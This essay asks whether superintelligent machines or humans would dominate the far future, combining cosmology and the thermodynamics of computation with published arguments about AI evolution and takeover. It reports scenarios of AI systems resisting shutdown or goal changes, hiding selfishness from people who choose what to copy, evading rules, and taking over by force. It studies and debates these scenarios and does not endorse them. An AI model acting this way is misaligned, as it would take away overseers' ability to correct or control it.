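# Whether Superintelligent AI or Humans Would Dominate the Far Future, and How Much the Universe Could Compute

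## What does the question mean, and what physics does it need?

The universe is about 13.8 billion years old and, on the standard account of cosmology, will expand forever. Astronomers, philosophers and AI researchers have asked what will become of intelligence over that future, and their discussion centers on three linked questions. Would biological humans and their descendants dominate the far future, or would superintelligent machines, meaning artificial systems that far surpass the best humans in practically every intellectual task? How much computing could the dominant group do before the universe runs out of usable energy? And what could it learn about the laws of nature with that much computing?

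The astronomer Martin Rees, among others, expects postbiological minds, which run on engineered hardware instead of living tissue, to dominate the far future. Part of the case is that if nearly all the thinking that physics permits takes place far from Earth and long after the Sun has died, whatever can live in those conditions will do nearly all of it. The answer to the first question therefore depends partly on the second, whose answer depends on energy, temperature and time. The third question adds a complication, because a mind with enormous computing power and nothing left to observe may be unable to tell a true theory from a false one.

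Physicists call the study of the far future of stars, galaxies and space "physical eschatology". Ćirković, in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, traces the word's use in astrophysics to a 1969 article by Rees. He also describes a problem for the whole subject, which he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Even someone who could calculate perfectly would need to know that their list of physical laws was accurate and complete, and no observation could establish that. Every date and total in this field therefore assumes that the known laws are the right ones and will stay the same.

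### Three senses of "dominate"

People who say that machines will dominate the future may mean that machines will do most of the thinking, that they will control most of the usable matter and energy, or that their goals will determine how those resources are used. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

Suppose that a billion years from now, computers orbit most of the stars in the Milky Way and do all but a trillionth of its thinking. A few billion humans decide what the galaxy should be like, and the machines work out how to achieve that and carry it out. Machines dominate the thinking, but human goals still dominate, because different human wishes would have produced a different galaxy. It is less clear who controls the resources. The machines manage every asteroid and power line, while the humans hold a veto. If the veto works, it seems right to say that humans are in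 control. But if no human could ever follow events well enough to know when to use it, the machines are in control in practice, even if humans have the legal authority.

The senses can also differ in the other direction, with a machine's goal dominating a universe that contains almost no thought. A fleet of simple self-copying probes, following one instruction that nobody can cancel any longer, might turn galaxy after galaxy into some useless product.

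Humans could also lose the far future without machines winning it. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, which works out how far physics would let a civilisation spread, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) remarks that a civilisation's values may drift over billions of years until its original aims fail and something very different replaces them. One might then say that new civilisations had replaced the old one. This could happen to a purely human civilisation.

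The parties would be dividing up or fighting over the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use.

### Powers of ten and the cosmic timetable

The numbers involved are too long to write out, so physicists use powers of ten. 10^3, with an exponent of 3, means 10 × 10 × 10, or a thousand. 10^9 is a 1 followed by nine zeros, or a billion. A negative exponent gives a fraction, so 10^-3 is one thousandth. Multiplying two powers of ten adds their exponents, so a thousand times a billion is 10^12, or a trillion. An "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten.

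Exponential notation is so compact that it can mislead. The number 10^100 is 10^90 times as large as 10^10, though it may look only ten times as large. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

Adams and Laughlin (1996), in *A Dying Universe*, organise the whole future on this scale. They count time in "cosmological decades", each lasting ten times as long as the one before. The tenth decade is the one around 10^10 years, and the eleventh is the one around 10^11 years. The timetable below uses their dates, except for the date when the Local Group becomes isolated, which Ord calculated. The Local Group is the Milky Way, Andromeda and some fifty smaller galaxies that gravity holds together.

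| Years from now | Event |
|---|---|
| about 5 × 10^9 | The Sun exhausts the hydrogen in its core and swells into a giant |
| about 1.5 × 10^11 | Expansion cuts the Local Group off from all other galaxies |
| 10^12 to 10^14 | Galaxies run out of gas for new stars, and the smallest stars burn out |
| 10^19 to 10^20 | Chance encounters throw most of the dead stars out of their galaxies |
| about 10^37 | Ordinary matter decays, if protons are unstable |
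| 10^38 to 10^100 | Black holes are the last large objects, and they slowly evaporate |
| after 10^100 | Only thin radiation and stray particles remain |

A star of the Sun's mass burns hydrogen for about 10^10 years, and the Sun is nearly halfway through. Whether it then swallows the Earth depends on how much gas it loses first, since a lighter Sun would let the planets drift outwards. If it does, friction will drag the Earth down within about fifty years.

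The Sun will die long before most other stars. A star's lifetime rises by a factor of a thousand or more when its mass falls tenfold, so a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass lasts around 10^13 years. Small stars burn dimly, and the smallest also mix their gas so thoroughly that they can use all their hydrogen. Adams and Laughlin estimate that about 80 percent of the stars ever formed have hardly begun to age. Stars will therefore still be shining in the Local Group when it becomes isolated, and they will keep shining for at least a hundred times as long as it took to become isolated.

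Even so, the age of stars is only about one part in 10^86 of the time covered. It ends at about 10^14 years, and the last black holes disappear at about 10^100 years. Black holes last so long because they lose mass only through Hawking radiation, a faint glow that quantum theory predicts at their edges. One with the mass of a star takes about 10^65 years to disappear.

The later rows are less secure than the earlier ones. Nobody has seen a proton decay, and experiments have only put a lower limit on its lifetime. If protons are stable, dead stars survive far longer than the table shows. Adams and Laughlin call the constancy of physical laws over such times an "article of faith". They also wrote shortly before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Most of their timetable still holds, because the expansion of space has little effect on how long a star or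 black hole lasts. But the discovery weakens their suggestion that ever larger regions of matter might keep collapsing into ever larger black holes and so supply energy without end. In an accelerating universe, those regions move apart too fast to collapse.

### Expansion, the event horizon and its temperature

Galaxies recede from one another because the space between them stretches, and the farther away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes. Gravity alone would slow this expansion, but in the late 1990s astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up. They named the unknown cause dark energy. It makes up about 70 percent of the energy density of the universe. The leading candidate is a cosmological constant, which could be an energy of empty space (Davis 2025, *The Expanding Universe*).

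The important property of such an energy is that it does not thin out. When all lengths double, the same matter fills eight times the volume and its density falls to an eighth. Each cubic metre of space, old or new, still has the same dark energy as before. Matter therefore counts for less and less, and the expansion settles into a steady rhythm in which, on Ord's figures, lengths double every 12 billion years. Gravity and other forces still hold together whatever they already bind, so planets and galaxies do not swell along with space. (Constant dark energy is the standard assumption and may be wrong. If dark energy changes with time, the universe could end quite differently, by collapsing or by tearing itself apart.)

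Once the distances between galaxies double steadily every 12 billion years, light leaving the Milky Way can reach only galaxies that are less than 17.3 billion light years away when it departs. We can see why by tracking the light on a map of where the galaxies were at its departure. In the first 12 billion years, it crosses about 8.7 billion light years of the map. By then the distances ahead of it have doubled, so in the next 12 billion years it crosses only half as much of the map, then a quarter, then an eighth. The total, 8.7 + 4.3 + 2.2 and so on, never exceeds 17.3 billion light years.

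The distance that light can ever cover is the integral of c dt/a(t) over all future time, where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of space relative to its scale at departure. If space grows exponentially, a = e^(Ht), where H is the fixed rate of expansion, and the integral equals c/H, which is finite. In a universe containing only matter, a grows only as the two-thirds power of time, and the integral has no limit. *The expanding universe* (2017), a teaching text, concludes that such a universe has no horizon of this sort, so an observer who waited long enough could see an object at any distance.

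The cosmological event horizon is this boundary for incoming signals. Nothing happening now beyond it can ever affect an observer here or be seen from here. It is about 16.5 billion light years away at present and will settle at 17.3 billion. The horizon separates events rather than objects, so telescopes can still see many galaxies that are already beyond it, by light that set out billions of years ago. Davis points out that what those galaxies are doing today will never be visible from here.

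In 1977 Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed that a horizon of this kind should have a temperature. Quantum theory does not allow space to be perfectly still even when it is empty. An event horizon hides part of that restlessness from any one observer, and the part within reach looks exactly like faint heat. A good enough thermometer, floating in otherwise empty space, would settle at a temperature slightly above absolute zero. *Cosmological Constant and Maximum of Entropy for de Sitter Space* (2023) gives the formula in physicists' natural units as T = 1/(2πℓ), where ℓ is the distance to the horizon. With the constants put back it reads

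T = ħc / (2π k_B ℓ),

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, which converts temperature into energy. For a horizon at 17.3 billion light years this comes to about 2.2 × 10^-30 K.

The horizon temperature is a prediction that nobody has measured, and nobody could measure it at present because the sky is some 10^30 times warmer. Gibbons and Hawking derived it by assuming perfectly exponential expansion, which the real universe has not yet reached. *Cosmological horizons radiate* (2020) offers a proof that their formula holds for any flat space that keeps expanding. For the far future, the assumption hardly matters anyway, because the expansion approaches exponential over time.

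A black hole gives off radiation and shrinks until it disappears, but according to *Modave Lecture Notes on de Sitter Space & Holography* (2023), the cosmic horizon absorbs as much radiation as it emits, so it does not evaporate and its temperature stays fixed. If dark energy is constant, the universe therefore cools towards a minimum temperature and stays there.

### Bits, entropy and the price of erasing

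Temperature matters to a computer because forgetting produces heat, and produces less of it in the cold.

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between two possibilities that people usually label 0 and 1. Any physical object with two distinguishable states can store one. *Designing Memory Bits with Dissipation lower than the Landauer's Bound* (2018) uses the standard picture of a particle sitting in one of two neighbouring wells, where the left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. An operation is one elementary step of a computation. (How many such steps a computer can take in a second is a separate matter, which depends on its energy.)

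Some operations, such as flipping a bit, are reversible, which means the input can be worked out from the result. Others lose information. AND takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1, so a result of 0 could have come from any of three pairs, and a machine that keeps only the result cannot recover the input. Erasure is the simplest example of losing information, because it sets a bit to 0 whatever its previous value.

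Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in, given what is known about it. For W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is k_B ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system does not decrease, except in brief fluctuations.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer put these pieces together. A bit that may equally well be 0 or 1 has two possible arrangements and an entropy of k_B ln 2. After erasure it is certainly 0, with one arrangement and an entropy of zero. The bit has lost k_B ln 2, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. It follows that

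Q ≥ k_B T ln 2,

and this least amount of heat is Landauer's limit.

The second law applies here because the laws of motion never take two different states of an isolated system to the same state. If a bit ends up as 0 whether it began as 0 or as 1, the difference between those two histories must survive outside the bit, in the jostling of nearby atoms, which is heat. *Hamiltonian Memory* (2020) reports that Landauer similarly concluded that no isolated system that conserves its energy can perform the erasure, so an erasable bit needs surroundings that will absorb heat.

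A thought experiment by the physicist Leo Szilard also leads to this figure. *Minimising the heat dissipation of quantum information erasure* (2015) describes the set-up: a single gas particle sits in a box that can draw heat from surroundings at temperature T. Someone slides a partition into the middle, notes which side the particle is on, and lets the particle push the partition away and lift a weight. Each round turns k_B T ln 2 of heat into useful work. Before the next round, someone must erase the note, which takes at least k_B T ln 2 of work, as much as the engine gained. Otherwise the engine could run forever on heat from its surroundings alone, which the second law forbids.

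*The Thermodynamic Cost of Erasing Information in Finite-time* (2022) explains that a complete erasure reaches the Landauer limit only if it is infinitely slow, so in practice it gives off more heat. An unreliable erasure can give off less heat than the limit because it doesn't fully erase the information. If it succeeds nine times in ten, the minimum heat falls by about half.

A minority of physicists reject Landauer's account more thoroughly. *Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* (2014) argues that changing a bit in either direction releases heat, at least about k_B T ln(1/ε), where ε is the chance of an error. For one error in 10^15, that is about 50 times Landauer's figure, a small difference when estimates of total computation vary by tens of orders of magnitude. It would matter more that reversible steps also release heat, because many of the highest estimates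 of future computing assume that they need not. Most physicists side with Landauer, and *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review that covers the objections at length, describes the principle as widely accepted.

At room temperature, about 300 K, the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, could therefore erase some 3.5 × 10^20 bits. In deep space today, the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the hot early universe, has a temperature of 2.725 K, which lowers the limit to 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. Refrigerating a computer below that temperature does not reduce the total energy needed, because pumping the heat out to the warmer sky takes work. Even with an ideal refrigerator, the total per bit is k_B ln 2 times the temperature of the sky. The limit therefore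 depends on the coldest place available for dumping heat. If that place were at the horizon temperature, erasing a bit would take about 2 × 10^-53 joules, roughly 10^30 times less than under the present sky.

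## Why expect machines rather than humans to inherit the cosmos?

In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that many such early predictions rested on the mistaken belief that evolution pushes life towards ever greater perfection, which led people to expect something better than humans to come next.

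Modern authors do without that idea. The best known are Rees; Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA; the roboticist Hans Moravec; and Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research. They wrote for different purposes and none of them set out every step, but their writings together contain an argument with five premises:

1. Machines can come to think better than brains, because size and chemistry limit brains.
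2. Space suits machines and harms living bodies, and journeys between stars outlast human lives.
3. Machines can redesign themselves far faster than natural selection changes animals.
4. Whoever expands fastest ends up with most of the matter and energy.
5. The machine era would last billions of years, against a few thousand for technological humans.

The premises about brains, redesign and duration support the claim that machines will do most of the thinking, and those about space and expansion support the claim that machines will control most of the resources. None of the five shows whose goals would decide how those resources are used. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) offers an argument that would fill this gap.

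### What limits a brain

Rees argued in Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015) that chemistry and metabolism limit how large and powerful a "wet" brain can become, and that human brains may already be near the limit. A human brain has to fit inside a skull, and it uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Computers can be built larger than a skull and can draw as much power as their owners can supply.

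*Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky 1994) gives figures for the limits of human learning and speed, which Rees does not. It cites the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the Landauer of the erasure limit), who reviewed experiments that tested people's memory of text, pictures, words and music. Nobody learned more than about two bits per second for long. At that rate, someone who learned for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would store about three billion bits, which is less than a compact disc holds. Minsky also notes that events in computer chips happen millions of times faster than those in brain cells. He imagines minds that think a million times faster than people do, for whom half a minute would seem as long as a year.

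The second comparison is weaker than it looks because it compares individual components, and slow components can do a great deal when billions of them work at once. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* compares totals. It estimates that one gram of rat brain does the work of about 5 × 10^10 computer instructions per second and scales this up by weight to nearly 10^14 for a human brain, which it calls a "risky extrapolation". Personal computers in 1999 were a million times slower than that. A single AI chip now does more than 10^14 simple arithmetic operations per second, yet machines still cannot do everything that people can. Either the estimate was too low or, more likely, speed was never the only obstacle, and engineers also have to find the right things to compute.

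Machines could surpass brains even if all these numbers are wrong. Brains show that matter can think, and evolution built them from cells that carry signals at no more than about 120 metres per second, so it would be surprising if they were the best possible design. Anyone who denies that machines could ever surpass brains has to claim either that thought depends on something in living tissue that nobody can copy, or that engineers will never learn how to copy it. In *Cultural evolution, the postbiological universe and SETI* (2003), later published as the book chapter *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick admits that philosophers dispute the first point and simply assumes that machines can match human intelligence. Minsky thought that every supposed proof that machines must lack some ingredient of thought assumes its conclusion.

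Machines might solve problems better than people without having any inner life. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue that lacking an inner life would not stop machines from taking over. They think a future of unconscious machines would be bleak, but that people should welcome conscious ones.

Recent evidence is mixed on when machines might overtake people. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and the ratings were Anthropic's own assessment, made using its own models. The forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June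 2026) suggest slower progress. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) expects it in 2047. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

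### Bodies and machines in space

Moravec told the journalist Charles Platt in 1995 why robots would leave Earth. According to Platt's *Superhumanism*, robots need no air, zero gravity does not disorient them, and engineers can easily shield them from radiation. The asteroid belt holds vast amounts of minerals, and a small "seed colony" could use local ore and sunlight to build everything it needed, including more robots. Rees adds in the Nautilus essay that open space would be a better building site than any planet because very large, light structures can hold together there.

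Distance is another obstacle for people. Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres per second, would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years, which a crew could survive. But even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

A human crew would age less on a ship moving at almost the speed of light, because time passes more slowly on board. But to cross the galaxy in 50 years of ship's time, the ship would need about 1.8 × 10^20 joules for each kilogram of its mass, roughly what humanity now uses in three or four months. A machine weighing a few grams would therefore need far less energy to make the trip than a ship carrying people, with their cabin, food and air.

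None of this proves that biological life cannot travel to other stars. Rees told Matt Warren, an editor at The Conversation, that robots will make the journey beyond the solar system, but in the Nautilus essay he allows for organic travellers who have conquered ageing or learned to hibernate, and for cargoes of DNA. He does not discuss there a ship large enough to carry people whose descendants would complete a journey longer than a human life. Once machines had reached another star, they could also build warm, shielded habitats for people to live in.

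In *On the Future* (2018), Rees expects the first settlers on Mars to be badly suited to the place and out of reach of regulators on Earth, which will give them both the motive and the freedom to change themselves with genetic engineering and implants. If he is right, the harshness of space will lead some humans to become something no longer human before machines compete with them.

Space is hazardous for machines too. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting about machine intelligences that would draw their power from the hot gas around giant black holes. Curtis, Adams and colleagues estimate that radiation and winds near a very active black hole could completely wear away the machines' panels in under a million years, perhaps in only thousands. A machine civilisation there would have to keep repairing itself, as living things do, to last.

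Machines also have a more lasting advantage, because they can use sunlight more efficiently. A person needs about 100 watts from food, 20 of which go to the brain. Crops store roughly 1 percent of the sunlight that falls on them, so feeding one person takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight. A solar panel that converted a fifth of the same light would supply 2,000 watts, enough to run a hundred machines that each use as much power as a brain. Nobody has built a machine that thinks as well as a person on 20 watts. But if somebody does, machines will be able to do about a hundred times as much thinking as people living on the same light, even where people can live comfortably.

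### Redesign and reproduction

Natural selection cannot plan, and it does not pass on most of what an animal learns. A violinist's children still have to learn the violin. Minsky described an "unnatural selection" that can use explicit plans and pass on acquired skills. When one robot has learned to open a door, its makers can copy the skill to a million others the same day.

Dick contrasts the human brain, which has kept roughly the same size and structure for 100,000 years, with a self-copying machine, which could pass on to its successor everything that it and its ancestors had learned. Hendrycks adds that a human generation takes nine months of pregnancy and about twenty years of upbringing, and that a child inherits only half of each parent's genome. A program can copy itself almost at once, either perfectly or with edits.

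If machines can also do engineering, their progress may speed up. Curtis and colleagues trace this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1966 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Machines could also reproduce quickly. Minsky supposed that a machine working on the scale of atoms might take a week to copy itself. If every copy did the same, one machine would become 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, after thirty weeks.

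No such process continues forever, and a single technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, growing fast and then levelling off near some physical limit. The astronomer Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, accepts this but argues that a civilisation's overall ability can keep growing exponentially for a long time, because new technologies take off as old ones level off. That may be too optimistic. He bases it partly on an estimate that human knowledge doubled every 100 years until about 1900 and every 25 years by about 1950, and it is unclear how anyone could measure this. However, the comparison with biology does not depend on his argument. If machines improved for only a thousand years and then stopped, natural selection would have had only about forty generations to change humans.

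A more awkward objection is that humans can redesign themselves too. Dick thinks the structure of the brain will limit genetic engineering. Minsky expected people to replace every part of the body and eventually the brain, and he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that our "own artificial progeny" would usurp the human race, but he hoped people would take pride in them as descendants. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* presents the space-dwelling superminds that Moravec calls "Exes" as postbiological humans. These writers all predict that biological brains will lose their lead, but they disagree about whether humans will have lost anything to an outsider.

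### The race for matter and energy

Suppose two groups of robots begin with equal numbers in the same planetary system. One grows by 2 percent a year and the other by 1 percent. After a thousand years, the faster group is about 19,000 times as large. Once they run short of raw materials, each group can grow only by taking from the other or by moving outwards.

Small differences in speed can have a large effect on who settles distant stars. Suppose two rival fleets leave at the same time, one travelling at 0.50 times the speed of light and the other at 0.49 times. The faster fleet reaches a star 1,000 light years away after 2,000 years, and the slower one arrives 41 years later. If the faster fleet can hold what it reaches, its 2 percent advantage in speed gives it nearly everything, because the slower fleet will find every distant star in that direction occupied.

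In the interview with Platt, Moravec described how such a race might begin. Companies run by robots move factories and research into space, where materials are cheap and no regulator interferes. Humans remain in charge as long as they own the parent companies. Then one company goes bankrupt, and its research division carries on without an owner as what Moravec calls "superintelligent wildlife". Competition drives its descendants to turn all nearby material into machines and use all available sunlight.

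These machines would have reason to want more matter even if they cared only about thinking. Moravec's 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* observes that hardly any of the matter around us is doing interesting work, and predicts that machines would rearrange it until every bit stored something useful or took part in a computation. Participants in the Dyson Minds workshop discussed a strategy they named "Spread and Suppress", in which a machine mind would try to be first to reach the giant black hole at a galaxy's centre, where the most power is available, and would then keep everyone else away.

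Rees and Livio object in their Scientific American essay that aggression and expansion are legacies of natural selection, and that machines would evolve without it. Their machines might spend a billion years in quiet contemplation. But if a thousand machine civilisations stay at home and one expands, that one will eventually hold most of the matter unless the others stop it. The objection therefore works only if every machine civilisation stays at home, or if those that do are willing to fight any that expand. If they all stayed at home, most of the cosmic endowment would go unused and nobody would control it.

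The expansion premise also doesn't show whether the winners of the race would be humans or machines. It supports a machine future only when combined with the earlier premise that the fastest space travellers will be machines. Even then, people could own those machines and have them claim stars on their behalf.

### At some time, not soon

Rees expects inorganic intelligence to overtake humans within one or two centuries and then last for billions of years. Dick estimates that biological technological civilisation lasts about a thousand years, while its successors last a billion.

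Humans might go on living beside the machines, in which case such ratios would not settle the matter. Suppose ten billion people do so for the next billion years. Their brains would run on 2 × 10^11 watts, while the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. If machines used a thousandth of the Sun's output, and used it no more efficiently than brains do, they would still do about two trillion times as much thinking as the people. Machines could therefore do nearly all the thinking without outlasting humans, because their share depends more on how much energy they use than on how long they last.

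The date when machines surpass humans matters very little. Rees says that the dispute is about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel", and that even slow technological change takes less than a millionth of the time that lies ahead. If machines needed another million years to surpass humans, that delay would take up only 0.02 percent of the five billion years before the Sun becomes a giant, and one part in 10^8 of the time during which stars will shine.

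The argument is about the next million years, so its proponents' poor record with dates counts against their timetables but barely weakens the argument itself. Moravec told Platt that in the 1970s he had expected machines to equal humans by the mid-1980s, and that he added another twenty years after a more careful calculation in about 1978. By 1995 he was forecasting robots that could repair cars and clean bathrooms by about 2010, but no such robot was on sale that year. He also forecast machines that could do every human job better by about 2040.

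The argument requires that nothing permanently prevents such machines. If the chance that somebody built a machine that surpassed humans were only one in 10,000 each year, the chance that nobody did so in 100,000 years would be about e^-10, or one in 22,000. This assumes that the yearly chance never falls to zero. It would fall to zero if humans died out first, and Dick cites an estimate by the philosopher John Leslie that civilisation has a 70 percent chance of lasting another five centuries. It would also fall to zero if a government banned the research and enforced the ban for as long as civilisation lasted. People have never kept up any prohibition for even ten thousand years, though they have rarely had reason to try.

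### Dick's intelligence principle

Dick believes that no such ban would last because of what he calls the intelligence principle. It holds that the main driving force of cultural evolution is the effort to maintain, improve and pass on knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." According to this principle, any society that can become more intelligent, whether through biotechnology or AI, will do so or will refuse "at its own peril."

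From this he derives a rough timetable that starts when a civilisation first develops radio and computer technology. For the first hundred years, the civilisation is biological. Between 100 and 1,000 years, it may consist of people who have merged with machines or altered their genes. After 1,000 years, it is almost certainly postbiological. By this timetable, human civilisation has only recently entered the middle stage. The workshop report by Curtis and colleagues, who include Dick, still uses the principle as a reason to take machine civilisations seriously.

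Dick admits that his argument has little support. Social scientists have no accepted theory of how cultures evolve, and he says that without one he can only extend current trends and add some very general evolutionary ideas. He also cites evidence that the human brain has stayed the same for 100,000 years, which is odd if intelligence always improves when it can. The usual explanation is that larger brains use more energy and make birth more dangerous, so at some point the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. Most animals never developed large brains. Intelligence is one of many ways to succeed, and whether more of it helps depends on its disadvantages and who the competitors are.

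Societies also turn down chances to improve themselves. Many countries forbid doctors to edit the genes of embryos that will become children, even though such editing might one day raise intelligence. Dick considers such objections, including the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's case for regulating biotechnology, and replies that they "may lose their impact over the longer term" because societies that hold back will fall behind those that do not. The principle therefore depends on competition. A society with no rivals can refuse to become more intelligent without suffering a penalty from outside, and a worldwide agreement would put every society in that position.

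### Does natural selection favour machines?

Hendrycks builds his argument on competition. He follows the biologist Richard Lewontin, who showed that natural selection occurs wherever three conditions hold: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. It does not require genes or even life. Hendrycks thinks AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that do badly.

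Even a small advantage compounds under these conditions. If a design starts as 1 percent of all AI systems and people copy it 10 percent more often than its rivals in each round of development, it will make up more than half after fifty rounds. According to Hendrycks, AI systems can go through many generations in minutes, so fifty rounds might take very little time.

He expects selfish systems to have the advantage, meaning systems that spread themselves at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. One of his examples compares an AI instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught. The second has more options and will sometimes earn more, so companies under pressure will prefer it. Likewise, a system that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. The five premises did not specify what "dominate" means, but if he is right, it means that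 the most widespread machines will pursue their own spread and human goals will stop deciding how anyone uses resources.

An equation that Hendrycks cites, due to the theorist George Price, helps to locate the disagreement. Let z measure some trait of a design, such as its willingness to break rules, and let w be the number of copies it leaves. The average of z then changes in each round by

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)] / w̄,

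where w̄ is the average number of copies. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if rule-breakers leave more copies than others and negative if they leave fewer. The term E(w Δz) is an average over all designs of how far their copies differ from them, with more weight for designs that leave more copies. Lewontin's conditions establish that selection acts on AI systems. They do not tell us whether the covariance for selfishness is positive.

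Boudry and Friederich make this point. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by rarely letting dogs that attacked people reproduce. AI systems are likewise domesticated as long as humans decide which ones to copy. Language models do not produce their own successors by competing in the wild. Companies can discard selfish systems, which makes the covariance negative, and they can retrain each new version, which lowers the second term.

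The two philosophers also doubt that AI development is much like Darwinian evolution. Animals inherit traits from one or two parents and change in small steps, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from every rival and sometimes replace a whole design at once. This weakens selection, because there are no separate lines of descent for it to favour.

Boudry and Friederich do not conclude that domesticated AI is safe. Breeders have made dogs vicious on purpose, and armies may want vicious machines. A clever AI might also hide its selfishness from those who choose what to copy. Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection assumes the AI is already selfish, so it cannot explain how selection made it selfish, though they accept that such deception could still end in disaster. They set aside a rival argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to survive and gather resources, with or without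 selection. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked.

Boudry and Friederich's reply is persuasive about the AI systems that companies sell today. It is much less reassuring over billions of years, because it holds only while somebody controls how the machines are copied. They agree with Hendrycks that machines which "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources, would be a grave danger. Moravec's example of a bankrupt company shows that machines might escape control for an ordinary reason.

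They suggest that even feral machines might plan their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection, which is close to what Rees and Livio expect. But selection would still act among groups of machines even if each group planned its own evolution. If a hundred machine civilisations each choose their future with perfect foresight, and five choose to expand, those five will still end up with most of the stars.

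This selection favours expansion, and a civilisation can expand without being hostile to humans. A fleet with human goals would lose little speed, because it could claim the stars first and pursue those goals afterwards. Human goals would be a disadvantage only if they made the fleet slower or weaker, for example by requiring it to carry living passengers or wait for permission at each star. Human goals might therefore survive even unrestrained competition in space, if people had given them to the fastest fleet and the fleet kept them.

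Hendrycks himself writes that "unprecedented" coordination across the world could prevent the competition and so stop natural selection. A single power that controlled all advanced machines could remove any of Lewontin's three conditions. It could allow only one design, forbid machines to copy themselves, or share out resources so that no design gained by spreading faster. If it wanted its civilisation to stay the same, it could even prevent accidental change by having machines correct their errors. Minsky noted that many computers keep spare copies of their most important programs and regularly check them for errors, which no animal does, presumably because a species that corrected every error could no longer adapt.

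Such a power would have to act before expansion began. Once probes had settled a star 1,000 light years away, news of a rebellion would take a thousand years to arrive, and any response would take at least a thousand more. The probes would therefore have to carry the rules with them, and their builders would have to test those rules well enough to trust them for longer than any human institution has lasted. Either a human government or a superintelligence could write the rules and end the competition, but a superintelligence might have no interest in preserving human goals.

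## Could humans keep control, or become the machines?

People who wanted human goals to govern distant stars would have to build those goals into the machines before the machines left. They might succeed or fail. They might also turn themselves into machines, or decide not to build such machines. The table shows who would dominate in each case.

| Outcome | Who does most of the thinking | Who controls most of the resources | Whose goals decide their use | What would make it last |
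|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines have goals of their own | Machines | Machines | The machines' | They copy their goals exactly and stop anyone from changing them |
| Machines serve human institutions | Machines | Humans in law, machines in daily practice | The founders', or those of whoever may amend the rules | Machines enforce the founders' rules |
| Humans upload themselves or merge with machines | Uploaded or merged people | The same people | Theirs, as long as competition does not reshape them | They can copy and speed themselves up as machines do |
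| Civilisation limits AI or stays near home | Humans, with modest machines | Humans, but only near home | Human goals near home, nobody's elsewhere | Someone enforces the limits everywhere |

One outcome can turn into another. Obedient machines may stop obeying, and people who start with a few implants may end up with nothing human left. Much of the dispute is about which of the four outcomes could last.

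Machines with goals of their own might take over by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that because companies train AI systems and do not really design them, a superintelligence would end up with goals that nobody chose. It would have a reason to keep those goals, because letting people change them would mean achieving less of what it wants now. It would also have uses for the matter and energy that keep people alive.

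Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that proving machines would gain vast power does not prove that humans would lose theirs. Gregory Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, thinks that AI would do best in cold, dry space and would have no reason to compete for Earth. Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so machines could leave that light to Earth and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky has replied that billionaires don't give small sums to strangers just because they wouldn't miss the money. This disagreement matters a great deal to people on Earth, but machines would dominate beyond Earth in all three senses whoever is right.

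### How a human-chosen order could last

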